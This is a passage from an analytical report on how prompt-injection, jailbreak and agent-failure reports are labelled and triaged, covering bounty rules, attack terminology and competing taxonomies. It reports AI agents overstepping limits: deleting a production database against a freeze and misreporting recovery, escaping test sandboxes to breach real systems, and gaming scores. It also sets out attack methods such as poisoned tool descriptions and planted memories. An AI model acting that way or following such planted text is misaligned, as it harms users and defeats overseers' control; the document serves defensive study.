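| Microsoft, GitHub Copilot Chat | Workspace Trust covers it | A barrier between file names and instructions | No |
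| Microsoft, Russell's reports | No security boundary crossed | Stricter checks on uploads and prompts | No |
| OpenAI, Tenable's report | None recorded | A barrier between SearchGPT's answers and the memory tool | No |

Only Anthropic's case clearly passes the test, because the company changed its decision without learning of any greater harm. Nor can the closure be explained by a deliberate choice to exclude such attacks from the programme, since Anthropic would then have had no reason to call it a mistake.

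The OpenAI case is weaker evidence that the label affected the outcome, because Rehberger's evidence changed between May and June 2024. He first showed false memories and then continuous theft, and a vendor that sorted reports purely by harm might have made the same two decisions. OpenAI may have closed the ticket because it considered the report a "Model Safety Issue", or staff may have judged the problem minor and chosen the nearest available heading. The same doubt applies to Google, which did not fix the problem FireTail reported. Google had considered what the attack could do and judged the harm to be small, and calling a false calendar entry a vulnerability would not have made it more harmful.

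These cases can't show how common the problem is. Nearly all the accounts come from researchers who disagreed with a vendor and had a blog or product that benefited from the publicity. A report that the vendor classified correctly and fixed in a week is much less interesting to write about, and researchers who accepted a wrong closure may never have written about it.

### What the bounty rules now cover

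OpenAI made the clearest rule change when it opened a Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026 to complement its existing security programme. The new programme accepts reports of attacks in which a third party's text reliably hijacks a user's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information (OpenAI, 2026). Jailbreaks are out of scope, except in occasional private campaigns on subjects such as biological weapons. OpenAI's safety and security teams can pass reports to each other.

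OpenAI thus classifies data theft by an outsider as "safety", the label it had used when it closed Rehberger's report. The label is still wrong by his distinction. But whether a label is correct matters less than what the vendor does with reports filed under it, and OpenAI now sends these reports to a team that wants them and will pay for them.

The rule could exclude serious attacks because it requires a hijack to work at least half the time. This threshold helps OpenAI reproduce the flaw and check the repair, but an attack that works one time in ten would still succeed against about 100 people if sent to 1,000. As models become more resistant, fewer of the attacks that still work will meet the threshold. OpenAI can still accept other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a definite repair.

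In May 2026 Anthropic replaced its disclosure programme with a public bug bounty. The rules of 7 May limit the bounty to flaws in "our infrastructure and code". Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations are out of scope and go to a separate mailbox. Anthropic also runs the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* for universal jailbreaks, which are general techniques that reliably get a model to break its rules whatever the request. Some of the reports that the main programme turns away therefore belong there.

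The new rules no longer exclude "adversarial testing of our models", one of the phrases that could have ruled out Rehberger's report, but they still don't mention prompt injection. A researcher who knows about the October 2025 reversal can be fairly confident that theft through planted instructions is covered, but one who reads only the rules has to infer this.

Two other Anthropic provisions would affect cases like these. The first treats flaws in a research preview as "non-core" for the first month, which would have included PromptArmor's attack on Cowork. The second applies to users who let Claude Code edit files without asking for permission. It makes them responsible for some of the consequences, such as when other software on the computer runs an edited file. Microsoft's reasoning on Workspace Trust is much the same, but researchers can read Anthropic's rule before they start work on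 a report.

Google excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme. In August 2026, SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* reported that the company Adversa AI couldn't submit a new Gemini jailbreak for that reason. According to TecnetOne, Microsoft applies a published "bug bar", a set of criteria for what counts as an exploitable vulnerability. The criteria include the security boundary, so whether a technique counts as a vulnerability can depend on what it reaches.

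### Sorting reports by their effect

Microsoft's approach depends least on what an attack is called. A triager could ask whether data left an account, whether somebody changed data without permission, and whether the software acted for someone who had no right to command it. With these questions, a triager would have settled the Files API report in minutes, because a file had moved from the victim's account to the attacker's. The triager would not have needed to decide whether the fault lay in the model or in the network settings.

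The list of qualifying effects has to cover more than stolen data. The planted memories of May 2024 would still have failed under a list limited to data theft, but they would have passed if it also included changes to stored data, as Rehberger argued at the time.

The report on hidden characters in Gemini would remain disputed because Google and FireTail agreed about what happened but disagreed about whether the vendor should prevent attackers from misleading users through a trusted assistant. Tenable's attack on Copilot Chat raises a similar difficulty. It sent a file out of the developer's computer, which looks like a clear security failure, but Microsoft thought the developer had accepted that risk by trusting the project. A triager would have to decide what the user had agreed to as well as what the attack did.

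Sorting reports by effect also favours attacks that someone has already developed into a full theft. A weakness is easiest to fix earlier, when a researcher can show only that a stranger's text reaches a tool it shouldn't. Vendors that wait for a complete demonstration give researchers a reason to build one, and meanwhile leave the weakness open to anyone else working on the same idea.

Jailbreaks would still need their own route. A jailbreak that gives real help with a weapon could be far worse than a leaked mailbox, but no data leaves an account and no user loses control of anything. Vendors will therefore probably keep two teams, and staff will sometimes send a report to the wrong one. OpenAI's arrangement for passing reports between teams makes that mistake much less serious. If Anthropic had used such an arrangement in October 2025, the triager who thought Rehberger's report was a safety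 issue could have forwarded it to the safety team, whose members might have noticed that a customer's files were going to a stranger.

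## Names for attacks on AI agents and for agents' own failures

Triagers who sort reports by effect still have to tell engineers how an attack worked, and there are now many terms for attacks on agents. As developers gave agents long-term memory and tools from other companies, researchers coined "memory poisoning", "tool poisoning" and "agent hijacking", along with brand names for single discoveries. Most of these terms describe different parts of an attack, so several can apply to the same attack. People may make a more serious mistake when an agent does damage that nobody told it to do, by giving the incident the name of an attack even though there was no attacker.

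### What each name describes

"Tool poisoning", like "indirect prompt injection", describes how an attack reaches the model. Many agents connect to outside software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that gives each tool a written description for the model to read. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced "tool poisoning" for malicious instructions hidden in such a description, which the user usually doesn't see. In a test on Cursor, the description of a tool that supposedly added two numbers got the agent to hand over the user's private access keys. Cursor asked the user to approve the action, but its dialog box didn't show the keys.

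A poisoned tool can also change how an agent uses a trustworthy one, an attack Invariant Labs calls "shadowing". An agent connected to a malicious adding tool and a trustworthy email tool sent every email to the attacker, whatever address the user gave. In a "rug pull", the tool's maker changes its description after the user has approved the tool.

Invariant Labs calls tool poisoning a specialised form of indirect prompt injection. Damianakis and Psounis similarly treat tool and memory poisoning as new channels for familiar kinds of text. The name "tool poisoning" is still useful to developers, because a filter applied only to incoming mail would miss a poisoned tool description. The application can instead show users the full description and store a digital fingerprint of the version they approve, so that it can refuse the tool if the description changes.

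"Memory poisoning" describes the lasting result of an attack. Microsoft uses the term when an outsider puts unauthorised instructions or "facts" into an assistant's memory, and the assistant then treats them as the user's own preferences. The false memories that Rehberger planted in ChatGPT are an example.

In its original sense, "agent hijacking" describes the loss of control. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) defines it as "a type of indirect prompt injection" in which planted instructions cause an agent to take unintended, harmful actions. About a year later, NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* described agent hijacking as "also known as indirect prompt injection". A planted line that only makes a chatbot write a misleading summary is an injection but not a hijacking under the earlier definition, whereas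 it is both if the terms are synonyms.

NIST's tests fit the narrower meaning, because they count an agent as hijacked only if it completes the attacker's task. In the competition, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts and hijacked each of 13 leading models at least once. But a single hijacking rate can combine very different harms. In the earlier tests, attackers tried to make agents do five tasks. They succeeded 57 per cent of the time on average, rising to 80 per cent when they tried each task 25 times. The tasks included sending a harmless email, running a malicious program and stealing the user's largest files. Agents often ran the program but stole the files much less often.

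"Goal hijacking" is older and less settled. Damianakis and Psounis trace it to Perez and Ribeiro, who distinguished it from prompt leaking in 2022. Palo Alto Networks uses it for one of the four results of a prompt attack that it lists. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) gives EchoLeak as the example of "Agent Goal Hijack". Cisco now counts jailbreaks as goal hijacking. So a reader who sees "goal hijacking" in a report can't tell whether it covers a user's request for a weapon recipe.

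In June 2025, Willison introduced the phrase "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, and advised users to avoid it. An assistant can meet these conditions for years without anyone attacking it. Vendors had promptly fixed the flaws behind almost all the thefts he listed, usually by blocking the route the data left by. But users who combine tools from several makers may create the trifecta themselves, and no single vendor can fix that for them.

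Willison wanted people to understand this danger and thought the term "prompt injection" no longer conveyed it. He wrote that developers who take the term to mean jailbreaking often ignore prompt injection because they see an embarrassing answer as the model maker's problem. He did not name any developers who had done this.

AgentWiki applies the trifecta to an attack on the coding tool Cline. The title of a bug report contained instructions to an AI bot that sorted such reports. The bot had access to secrets and could run commands, and the attack ended with the release of a malicious software package. AgentWiki also describes Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", which builds on the trifecta. Under this rule, an agent may work autonomously only if it has at most two of three properties in a session. Meta's third property covers the power to change things as well as to communicate with the outside,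 so the rule also applies to an agent that could delete a database, while the trifecta covers only data theft.

Each brand name refers to a single discovery. Reprompt and CoSnitch are attacks on Microsoft Copilot that the security company Varonis reported in 2026. In Reprompt, a link opened Copilot with the attacker's prompt already filled in, and Copilot then kept fetching new instructions from the attacker's server. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* describes CoSnitch as a chain of three flaws. One let a link run a prompt as soon as the user clicked it, and another let the attacker plant instructions in Copilot's memory when Copilot summarised a web page.

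The name "CoSnitch" comes from how the researchers found the flaws. They asked Copilot why it had refused their requests, and its explanations revealed how its defences worked. The name is useful for finding news about the case, but an engineer can't work out what to repair from it or from the single CVE number that Microsoft gave the whole chain. Varonis reported the flaws to Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed them in mid-August 2026. Varonis found no sign that criminals had used them.

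### Labelling one attack on the email assistant

Suppose the email assistant now has a long-term memory. On Monday, while preparing the morning summary, it opens a message from a stranger that looks like a supplier's notice. The message tells the assistant to remember that an outside "auditor" should receive a copy of all sales figures. On Thursday the user asks the assistant to send the September figures to a colleague. The assistant does so, but it also sends them to the stranger and adds the stranger's instructions to the colleague's copy, where the colleague's own assistant may read them.

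| Step | Names that fit | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant opens the stranger's message | Indirect prompt injection | Remove access to tools and memory while the assistant reads outside mail |
| The wording overcomes a refusal, if the model would have refused | Jailbreak | Safety training, or a filter for jailbreak wording |
| The assistant saves the instruction | Memory poisoning | Ask the user before saving anything |
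| On Thursday it does more than the user asked | Agent hijacking, goal hijacking | Compare each action with the user's request |
| The figures reach the stranger | Exfiltration | Let ordinary code block unapproved recipients |
| The instruction reaches a colleague's assistant | Self-replication, or a worm | Check outgoing mail for text copied from incoming mail |

The design also had the lethal trifecta before the stranger wrote anything. All these names are accurate, but a team that records only one may leave part of the attack in place. If the team records "indirect prompt injection" and deletes the message, the false memory will keep causing the agent to send figures to the stranger. If it records "memory poisoning" and clears the memory, the message will still be in the mailbox, and the agent may save the instruction again when it next writes a summary. Blocking unapproved recipients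 would stop the theft but leave both the message and the false memory in place.

### Promptware and its seven stages

Oleg Brodt, Elad Feldman, Bruce Schneier and Ben Nassi propose treating such a sequence as a whole in *The Promptware Kill Chain*. Their word "promptware", which Nassi had already used in a 2024 paper, means prompts that behave like malware by abusing an application's data, permissions and functions. A "kill chain" is a security term for the stages of an attack, each of which gives the defender a chance to stop it. The paper's chain has seven:

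1. *Initial access* is prompt injection, as on Monday.
2. *Privilege escalation* is jailbreaking, which overcomes a refusal.
3. *Reconnaissance* means getting the model to reveal which files, tools and other agents it can reach. Conventional attackers scout before they break in, but here the prompt does it from inside.
4. *Persistence* keeps the instructions available after the conversation ends.
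5. *Command and control* lets the attacker send new orders, as in Reprompt.
6. *Lateral movement* spreads the attack to other users, agents or devices.
7. *Actions on objective* are the harm itself, such as theft or an unauthorised payment.

An attack can skip or combine stages, although command and control requires persistence. The researchers offer the chain to help structure thinking and don't claim that the boundaries between stages are always sharp. They distinguish two kinds of persistence. A message in the mailbox takes effect again only if the assistant happens to retrieve it, while an instruction in long-term memory enters every later conversation.

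The chain is useful mainly because it directs attention to what happens after an injection succeeds. An assistant without memory, outgoing mail or connections to other agents is less dangerous than one with all three, even if both act on the same planted text. The researchers reviewed defences and found only three kinds against lateral movement, three against command and control, and none against reconnaissance. Defences that strictly prevented a stage, rather than making it less likely, generally restricted what the application could do.

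Brodt and colleagues also applied the chain to 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. Four or more stages appeared in none of the three from 2023, seven of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 since then. The most stages in any case was five. One case with five was Morris II, a worm that researchers demonstrated on email assistants in March 2024. It used role-play to get the assistants to comply, stole data and copied itself into outgoing mail, much like the stranger's message.

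These counts are weak evidence of how real attacks have changed, because the researchers chose prominent cases and many were demonstrations. They also counted generously. They counted four stages in EchoLeak, but a stricter count would find two, because its "persistence" is an email in a mailbox and its "privilege escalation" is Copilot automatically mixing retrieved text with other data.

Critics object most to equating privilege escalation with jailbreaking. Kodem's *Prompt Injection Was Never the Real Problem* (2026) argues that an agent's privileges depend on what its tools and surrounding software permit, and that many serious failures need no jailbreak. A company that focused on jailbreaks could make the model better at refusing while leaving it far too much access. McHugh's *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) divides the privilege escalation stage into "alignment bypass", which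 overcomes a refusal, and "capability abuse", which misuses permissions the agent already has. McHugh classes EchoLeak mainly as capability abuse.

The critics are right about the email assistant, which sends mail every day and so may have no reason to refuse a polite request to copy in an auditor. Brodt and colleagues partly accept this, writing that initial access may be enough when the model is instructed to do something it would normally do. But they still list some form of privilege escalation for most cases in their table, and the name encourages readers to look for a jailbreak that may not exist.

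Kodem also considers "malware" imprecise, since promptware has no executable program and its effects depend on the application's permissions. It criticizes the scheme for lacking rules to ensure that two analysts classify the same incident the same way. Kodem reviewed the first version, which had five stages. The later version added stages for reconnaissance and for command and control but reports no test of whether analysts agree. Kodem sells software that enforces limits on agents, so its emphasis on permissions suits its business, though McHugh reached much the same view of privilege escalation.

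### Advertisers who use the same mechanism

Businesses, as well as thieves, can plant lasting instructions in AI assistants. In 2026 Microsoft reported that companies were doing this through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. The button is a link that opens the reader's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page, followed by an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Some prompts included whole passages of marketing copy.

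Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found at least 50 such prompts from 31 companies in links sent by email. All the companies were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Makers of freely available tools for building the buttons marketed the tools as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

Microsoft named this "AI Recommendation Poisoning" after its purpose. It also classifies the buttons under the MITRE ATLAS numbers for prompt injection and memory poisoning, which an analyst would also use for the stranger's message. Reprompt and CoSnitch used pre-filled links too. An advertiser and a thief can therefore use the same kind of link and the same memory function, and change only the instruction.

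The buttons also don't fit neatly into the usual distinction between direct and indirect injection. The text enters as the user's message, which suggests direct injection, but a company wrote it and the user may never have read it. A filter that is more lenient with users' messages than with incoming mail would also be lenient with the advertisement.

Microsoft's study counts attempts and doesn't measure how many assistants saved the instructions or gave biased advice as a result. The prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce several behaviours reported in Copilot. The study's most alarming example, a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier, is fictional. The study also warns that the advertisements could lead to more serious attacks, because an assistant that has learned to trust a website may also trust the comments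 there, which anyone can write.

The same fixes apply whatever the sender's motive. An assistant can show the pre-filled prompt before running it, ask before saving a memory, and let the user delete saved memories. The motive matters more afterward, because a platform can ask a known company to remove a button.

### When nobody attacked the agent

In all these cases, somebody else's text changed what the assistant did. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* uses this as a test. If a user, an attacker, a tool's response or a poisoned document introduced the new direction, the event is goal hijacking. If there was no identifiable outside instruction, Cisco classifies it as one of three failures by the agent:

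- *Excessive agency*: the agent exceeds its authority, for example by skipping an approval or using a resource outside its task.
- *Goal drift*: the agent replaces its objective, adds unauthorised work or gradually abandons its limits.
- *Reward hacking*: the agent pursues the appearance of success, for example by manipulating the measure used to judge its work.

In July 2025 a coding agent, which Curity identifies as Replit's, deleted a live production database even though the user had declared a freeze and repeatedly told it to change nothing. The agent then wrongly reported that the deletion was irreversible. Cisco classifies the incident as excessive agency because the agent ignored a command to stop and no attacker was involved.

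Sotiropoulos and colleagues instead give the case as an example of "Rogue Agents", a category they associate with misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, the category covers "compromised or misaligned agents", so investigators can't tell from the heading whether to look for an attacker. The heading also suggests a motive that the facts don't establish, since the false report about recovery could have been a mistake.

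Curity lists another case in which an agent deleted a production database, at the rental-car software company PocketOS, which had a 30-hour outage. To apply Cisco's rule to this case, an investigator would have to find out whether the agent had read an instruction to delete the data.

The incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 happened during security tests. OpenAI's agents, running with reduced safeguards, escaped a test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's systems. Cisco reports that the agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board, and that many recognised they were outside the permitted scope but kept looking for ways to influence their score. Cisco classifies the incident as reward hacking combined with excessive agency.

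That classification fits the group but may not fit every agent in it. If one agent changed course because of another's message, the new direction came from outside that agent, and the change would count as goal hijacking under a literal reading of Cisco's rule. An investigator has to decide first whether to classify each agent or the whole system.

Anthropic's case is harder to classify. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs reviewed, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models were told to break into a fictional target, and the prompt described the exercise as a simulation without internet access. But a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the internet connected, and the prompt set no limits on where to look.

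The models were pursuing their assigned goal, so this was neither goal drift nor an outside attack. It was excessive agency if authority depends on what the organisations' owners had allowed, but less clearly so if it depends on what the models had reason to believe. Cisco's definition doesn't specify which test applies. The term "excessive agency" fits best where Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that a target was real and continued anyway. A newer research model stopped once it reached the same conclusion.

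Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It has an interest in that interpretation, but it acknowledges that Claude Mythos 5 went to lengths that "fall short of ideal behavior" even if the model believed it was in a simulation.

### Which controls the wrong label would miss

Fixes for prompt injection assume that hostile text causes the harm. A developer might filter that text, mark outside content as data, or reduce the agent's privileges while it reads outside content. None of these would have protected the production database, because no outsider's text was involved. The agent disobeyed the user's harmless instruction to change nothing. The NCSC advises lowering an agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text, but the user wrote this instruction, so the agent would have kept the user's full access.

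The table lists controls that such repairs could miss. Some are recommendations by Cisco or Anthropic, and the others follow from what went wrong.

| Event | Category under Cisco's rule | Controls that a prompt-injection repair could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Database deletion, 2025 | Excessive agency | A freeze that software enforces, approval before any deletion, and an independent check on whether the data is recoverable |
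| OpenAI's tests, 2026 | Reward hacking and excessive agency | Stronger network isolation, a scoring system the agents can't reach, and monitoring of contact between agents |
| Anthropic's tests, 2026 | Arguably excessive agency | A check of every internet connection before testing, a clear list of permitted targets, and live monitoring |

The two sets of controls overlap. Strict limits on tools protect a database from both hijacked and disobedient agents, so a company that followed the NCSC's wider advice to assume the worst about every tool would have some protection whichever label it used. There is also no sign that Replit, OpenAI or Anthropic treated these events as prompt injection. The claim that the wrong label could cause a future investigator to overlook something is therefore a prediction.

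Investigators can also make the opposite mistake. Cisco's rule depends on an *identifiable* outside instruction, which an investigator can identify only if somebody recorded what the agent read. If the email assistant's logs include Thursday's extra message but not Monday's email or the saved memory, the theft will look like excessive agency. The company might then tighten the assistant's permissions without searching other mailboxes for the same email. Cisco recommends complete records of messages, tool calls and the resulting changes. For the email assistant, those records would have to include every write to memory and the text that prompted it.

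## Proposals for a shared vocabulary: merging categories or splitting them

Complete records of what an agent read are less useful if two investigators file the same theft under different names. The problem goes well beyond "prompt injection" and "jailbreak". In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, a Palo Alto Networks study, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) collected the attacks mentioned in 932 papers and found one of them, GCG, under 29 names. GCG uses a computer search to find strings of characters that defeat a model's refusals. Several companies and research groups have proposed taxonomies to standardize the terms, but they disagree about whether to merge the disputed categories, keep them apart, or record several facts about each attack.

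### Why the aims of a taxonomy conflict

A shared taxonomy should lead different people to give the same attack the same label, have room for attacks nobody has thought of yet, and use labels that show which control is needed. A taxonomy with the single category "prompt attack" would fully meet the first two aims, because everybody would put the stranger's email, the weapon request and any new attack in it. But the email assistant's developer couldn't tell from the label whether to remove the sending tool or ask the model's maker for better safety training.

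Narrower categories can point to a security control, but analysts can disagree about every boundary between them. They also don't guarantee that new attacks will fit. Iyer and colleagues built 507 narrow categories, including 106 for attacks that no paper in their collection mentioned, but 60 of the categories became catch-alls that each hold at least ten distinct techniques. One of these, for subtly altered images, holds 126.

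A taxonomy's maintainers can control its growth by setting rules for new classes. Damianakis and Psounis sort prompt injections into six classes by how the attacker constructs the text. They will add a seventh only if, among other things, a new kind of attack works on the model in a way no existing class covers, appears in at least three independent sources and needs its own kind of defence. These rules keep the classes stable and tied to defences, but a new kind of attack can't get its own class until it has appeared in three independent sources.

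### Cisco merges goal hijacking and jailbreaking

Cisco, which sells filters for AI systems, first kept the two categories apart. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) described a taxonomy with four levels. An objective is what the attacker wants, a technique is a method of getting it, a subtechnique is a variant of that method, and a procedure is the exact text or tool used. The December 2025 version had 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. It left out procedures because they change too quickly to list.

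Goal hijacking was objective OB-001, and its techniques included direct and indirect prompt injection. Jailbreaking was objective OB-002. Obfuscation, or disguising the wording, was a subtechnique of direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking. An analyst who found an encoded instruction therefore had to decide which of the three attacks it belonged to before numbering it, even though the encoding might be identical in all of them.

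In September 2026 Cisco put both attacks under goal hijacking. It explained that five researchers would probably disagree on how to classify the hardest cases, and that making detectors separate such similar categories made the labels worse and detection less reliable.

For example, one annotator might label the role-play document that a stranger sends to the email assistant as an injection, while another labels a nearly identical document as a jailbreak. An injection detector would then be trained to classify the first document as an injection and the second as something else. A single category would remove this contradiction because both annotators would give the same label.

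That is a good reason to merge the labels used to train a detector, but Cisco's announcement gives no figures for how often researchers disagreed or how much detection improved after the merger. Letting one attack have both labels would also remove the contradiction, and Damianakis and Psounis allow this for their own classes.

Cisco's lower-level techniques still separate attacks by the source of the input and by the defences they call for. An analyst who files the stranger's email under goal hijacking can also record that it came from outside content, which is a possible reason to limit the assistant's tools. Analysts should agree more easily on the source than on whether to call an attack an "injection" or a "jailbreak", because they can check a good log to see where a text came from. But a manager who sees only a monthly count of goal hijacking can't tell whether the attackers are customers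 or outsiders.

The new version also reused old numbers. OB-002 now means "Agentic Autonomy Failures", and AITech-2.1, which used to mean the jailbreak technique, now means excessive agency. A log entry that gives only "AITech-2.1" could refer to a user asking for a weapon recipe or an agent deleting a database on its own. Cisco's 2025 report was already inconsistent, since its main text calls AITech-1.3 "Multi-Agent Prompt Injection" and its appendix lists the same number as "Goal Manipulation".

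### Definitions for a model to apply

Merging two categories removes the boundary between them, but annotators still have to decide what counts as goal hijacking. A definition of a sentence or two leaves many cases unclear, so Cisco writes a long specification, which it calls a constitution, for each technique.

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes how Cisco uses detailed specifications to label conversations. The specification for harassment runs to more than 300 lines and lists the required elements, the order of decisions, rulings on borderline cases and worked examples. A language model reads the whole document each time it labels a conversation. It gives one label for intent, meaning an attempt to cause harm or obtain harmful content, and another for harmful content. If a user makes a weapon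 request and the chatbot refuses, the conversation has harmful intent but no harmful content.

To improve a specification, the team has models from different companies label the same conversations. When the models disagree, an AI tool finds the passage that caused the disagreement and drafts a change. A person accepts, edits or rejects the change, and the models label the conversations again. People decide what the category should mean, and the models assign the individual labels.

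Berlin and Swanda compared how people and models classified 392 conversations using the same specifications. For non-violent crime, three people disagreed about intent in 301 cases per 1,000, while three models disagreed in 84. For harassment, the rates were close, at 43 for people and 38 for models. The people tended to rely on intuition instead of the specifications, and to choose one category when several applied.

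Longer definitions also made the models agree more often. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about content in 47 conversations per 1,000 when given a one-paragraph definition of harassment, and in 1.5 per 1,000 when given the full specification. The smaller GPT-5.4 Nano still disagreed with Opus in 7 per 1,000 with the full specification, down from 66. Cisco's summary for customers describes a fall from "up to 66" to "below 3", which combines Nano's starting figure with a final figure that only stronger models reached.

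These experiments covered harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime, and Berlin and Swanda didn't test the method on other subjects. Prompt injection may be harder, because even a long specification doesn't help if the model applying it lacks information about who wrote the text or what the user had authorised.

Cisco nevertheless uses the same kind of specification for prompt injection. In one nine-language test of its filter, the correct answers also came from Cisco's own taxonomy. The scores therefore measure how well the filter follows Cisco's definitions, which other companies might not accept. Agreement among the models has the same limitation, because they could all follow a specification that overlooks the stranger's email.

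### The argument for keeping the names apart

Fogel, writing before the merger and drawing on Willison's distinction, argues that separate names make it clear that the model's maker has to act on jailbreaks and the application's developer on prompt injection. Fogel compares injection to cross-site scripting, in which a browser works correctly but runs hostile code that a website should never have passed to it. A team that sees only the label "goal hijacking" doesn't know whether to demand a better model or remove a tool.

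This argument is weakest for direct injection, which can look just like a jailbreak. The disagreement with Cisco is also smaller than it seems. Cisco still separates attacks by the source of the input, but one level down, and Fogel's main complaint is that vendors don't specify which attacks their products cover. A vendor could fix that by listing on its product page which of Cisco's techniques the product covers.

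HiddenLayer, another AI security company, splits attacks much more finely. Parker, Simpson and Lu (2025), in *Introducing a Taxonomy of Adversarial Prompt Engineering*, wanted analysts to describe what a prompt did and how, instead of calling every clever one a jailbreak. Lu (2026), in *Updating HiddenLayer’s APE Taxonomy*, adds that "prompt injection" had come to describe delivery, behaviour, intent, impact and technique all at once. (APE stands for adversarial prompt engineering.)

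The taxonomy separates what an analyst can observe from what the analyst has to infer. Suppose the stranger's email claims to come from an auditor who needs the sales figures for a review. Under the definitions in HiddenLayer's *About the APE Taxonomy* and Lu's post, an analyst could classify it like this:

| Level | What it records | The auditor's email | Observed or inferred? |
|---|---|---|---|
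| Prompt | The exact text | The email itself | Observed |
| Technique | A repeatable method | Pretexting, an invented justification for a request | Observed |
| Tactic | A family of methods | Context manipulation | Observed |
| Objective | What the attacker seems to want | Theft of user data | Inferred |
| Impact | The wider consequence | Loss of confidentiality | Inferred |

Labelling an attack's technique and objective separately, for example as pretexting and theft, is much more informative than calling it "prompt injection". A team that trains filters can collect other examples of pretexting, while the developer of the targeted assistant can concentrate on stopping theft. An analyst can also label the technique immediately and leave the objective blank until there is more evidence.

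The classification is less useful if the email simply asks for the figures. Parker and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious prompt may use no special technique, so the analyst could have no technique to record. Yet this is the attack Fogel expects filters to miss. The classification also has no separate level for the sender. If the user typed the auditor's story, the analyst would record the same technique and tactic, but the developer would need a different defence.

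Taxonomies with fine divisions also need revising. The 2025 list of objectives included both "filter evasion" and "data leakage", although evading a filter is usually a step towards some other goal. In 2026 HiddenLayer reorganised the objectives under confidentiality, integrity and availability, which security teams already use to describe harm. It also removed four techniques and merged three more into others.

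### Recording separate facts

Another approach is to record several facts about an attack instead of choosing one name for it. For the email assistant, a useful record would contain the source of the text, the boundary it crossed, the technique and the effect. None of the published schemes described here uses exactly these four fields, but each field has a counterpart in at least one scheme. Jiamin Chang's group, from Microsoft and two universities, records the trust given to the source. Iyer and colleagues sort attacks by the layer of defence they bypass and by the attacker's target. Damianakis and Psounis classify attacks by technique and record delivery and goal separately.

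| Attack on the email assistant | Source | Boundary crossed | Technique | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user gets a weapon recipe | User | Safety training | Role-play | Forbidden content |
| A user gets school essays | User | Developer's rules | Plain request | Misuse of the service |
| An email gets the sales figures | Outsider | Content treated as instructions | Plain request | Data theft |
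| A document gets private files | Outsider | Content treated as instructions, and safety training | Role-play | Data theft |
| An email plants a rule about an "auditor" | Outsider | Content treated as instructions | False pretext | Changed memory, then data theft |

The record shows that a user broke the developer's rules, so nobody has to decide whether the school essays are an injection or a jailbreak. Each field also helps someone choose a control. The source shows which texts to check, the boundary shows who has to make the repair, the technique supplies examples for a filter, and the effect shows which actions to block.

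An analyst can usually work out a conventional name from these facts. For example, if the assistant treated an outsider's content as instructions, the attack is an indirect prompt injection under both MITRE's and NIST's schemes. But an analyst can't recover all the facts from that name, which doesn't indicate whether the attacker used role-play or changed the assistant's memory.

Chang and colleagues, the Microsoft-led group, use nine yes-or-no fields. They include a field only if it is distinct from the others and its value can change which defences work. Besides the trust given to the source, the fields record whether the attack

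- is split across several texts
- is hidden from the user
- needs decoding before a person can read it
- depends on a condition
- changes the agent's memory or settings
- concerns the subject of the user's request
- changes the agent's actions, or only their content
- lets the user's original task finish correctly.

Nine such fields have 2⁹, or 512, possible combinations, and the researchers wrote an example of each for an email assistant. In the basic example, an email about the week's schedule tells the assistant to abandon its summary and send a salary file to an outsider. In one variant, an instruction hidden in an attachment's metadata gets the assistant to save a rule for later and finish the summary as usual. A person reading the email wouldn't see the instruction, a check on the summary would find nothing wrong, and the rule would remain after the email was deleted.

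Real attacks differ as much. In one, a public bug report caused a coding agent to copy information from private projects into a public one. In another, a document about Albert Einstein caused Microsoft 365 Copilot to summarise it properly, ask whether the summary had helped, and save a malicious instruction in its memory when the user answered. Both are indirect prompt injections, but they differ in four of the nine fields.

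The researchers also tested whether these differences affect security scores. They took 40 attacks from the AgentDojo tests, none of which succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna without extra defences, and had a model rewrite each one so that it depended on a condition, concerned the user's subject and changed only the content of the agent's actions. Seven of the 40 rewritten attacks succeeded. Eight succeeded when the researchers added MELON, a defence that compares the agent's behaviour with and without the user's task. The sample is too small to show that MELON made things worse, but a perfect score on one kind of injection didn't carry over to another.

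A few products already use separate fields. Sheltron has released a small filter that estimates whether a text is an attack and separately labels its channel, objective and technique. The application also gives the filter the text's source and trust level, which the filter can't determine from the text alone. But Sheltron has published scores only for detecting attacks, so buyers can't tell how accurate the other labels are.

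Adding fields also makes labeling more work and creates more chances for error. Chang and colleagues had four models label 1,049 cases and compared the answers with human labels. The cheapest model cost less than a dollar, but it made mistakes, such as treating a transfer meant to leak private information as part of the user's bill payment because both were payments. They left the source field, which matters most for the email assistant, out of this test, and almost all the cases lacked the information needed to fill it in.

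### How to measure agreement

Cisco's claim about five researchers is one that an experiment could check. The simplest measure is the percentage of attacks to which two people give the same label, but people can agree by luck, especially when there are only two choices. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

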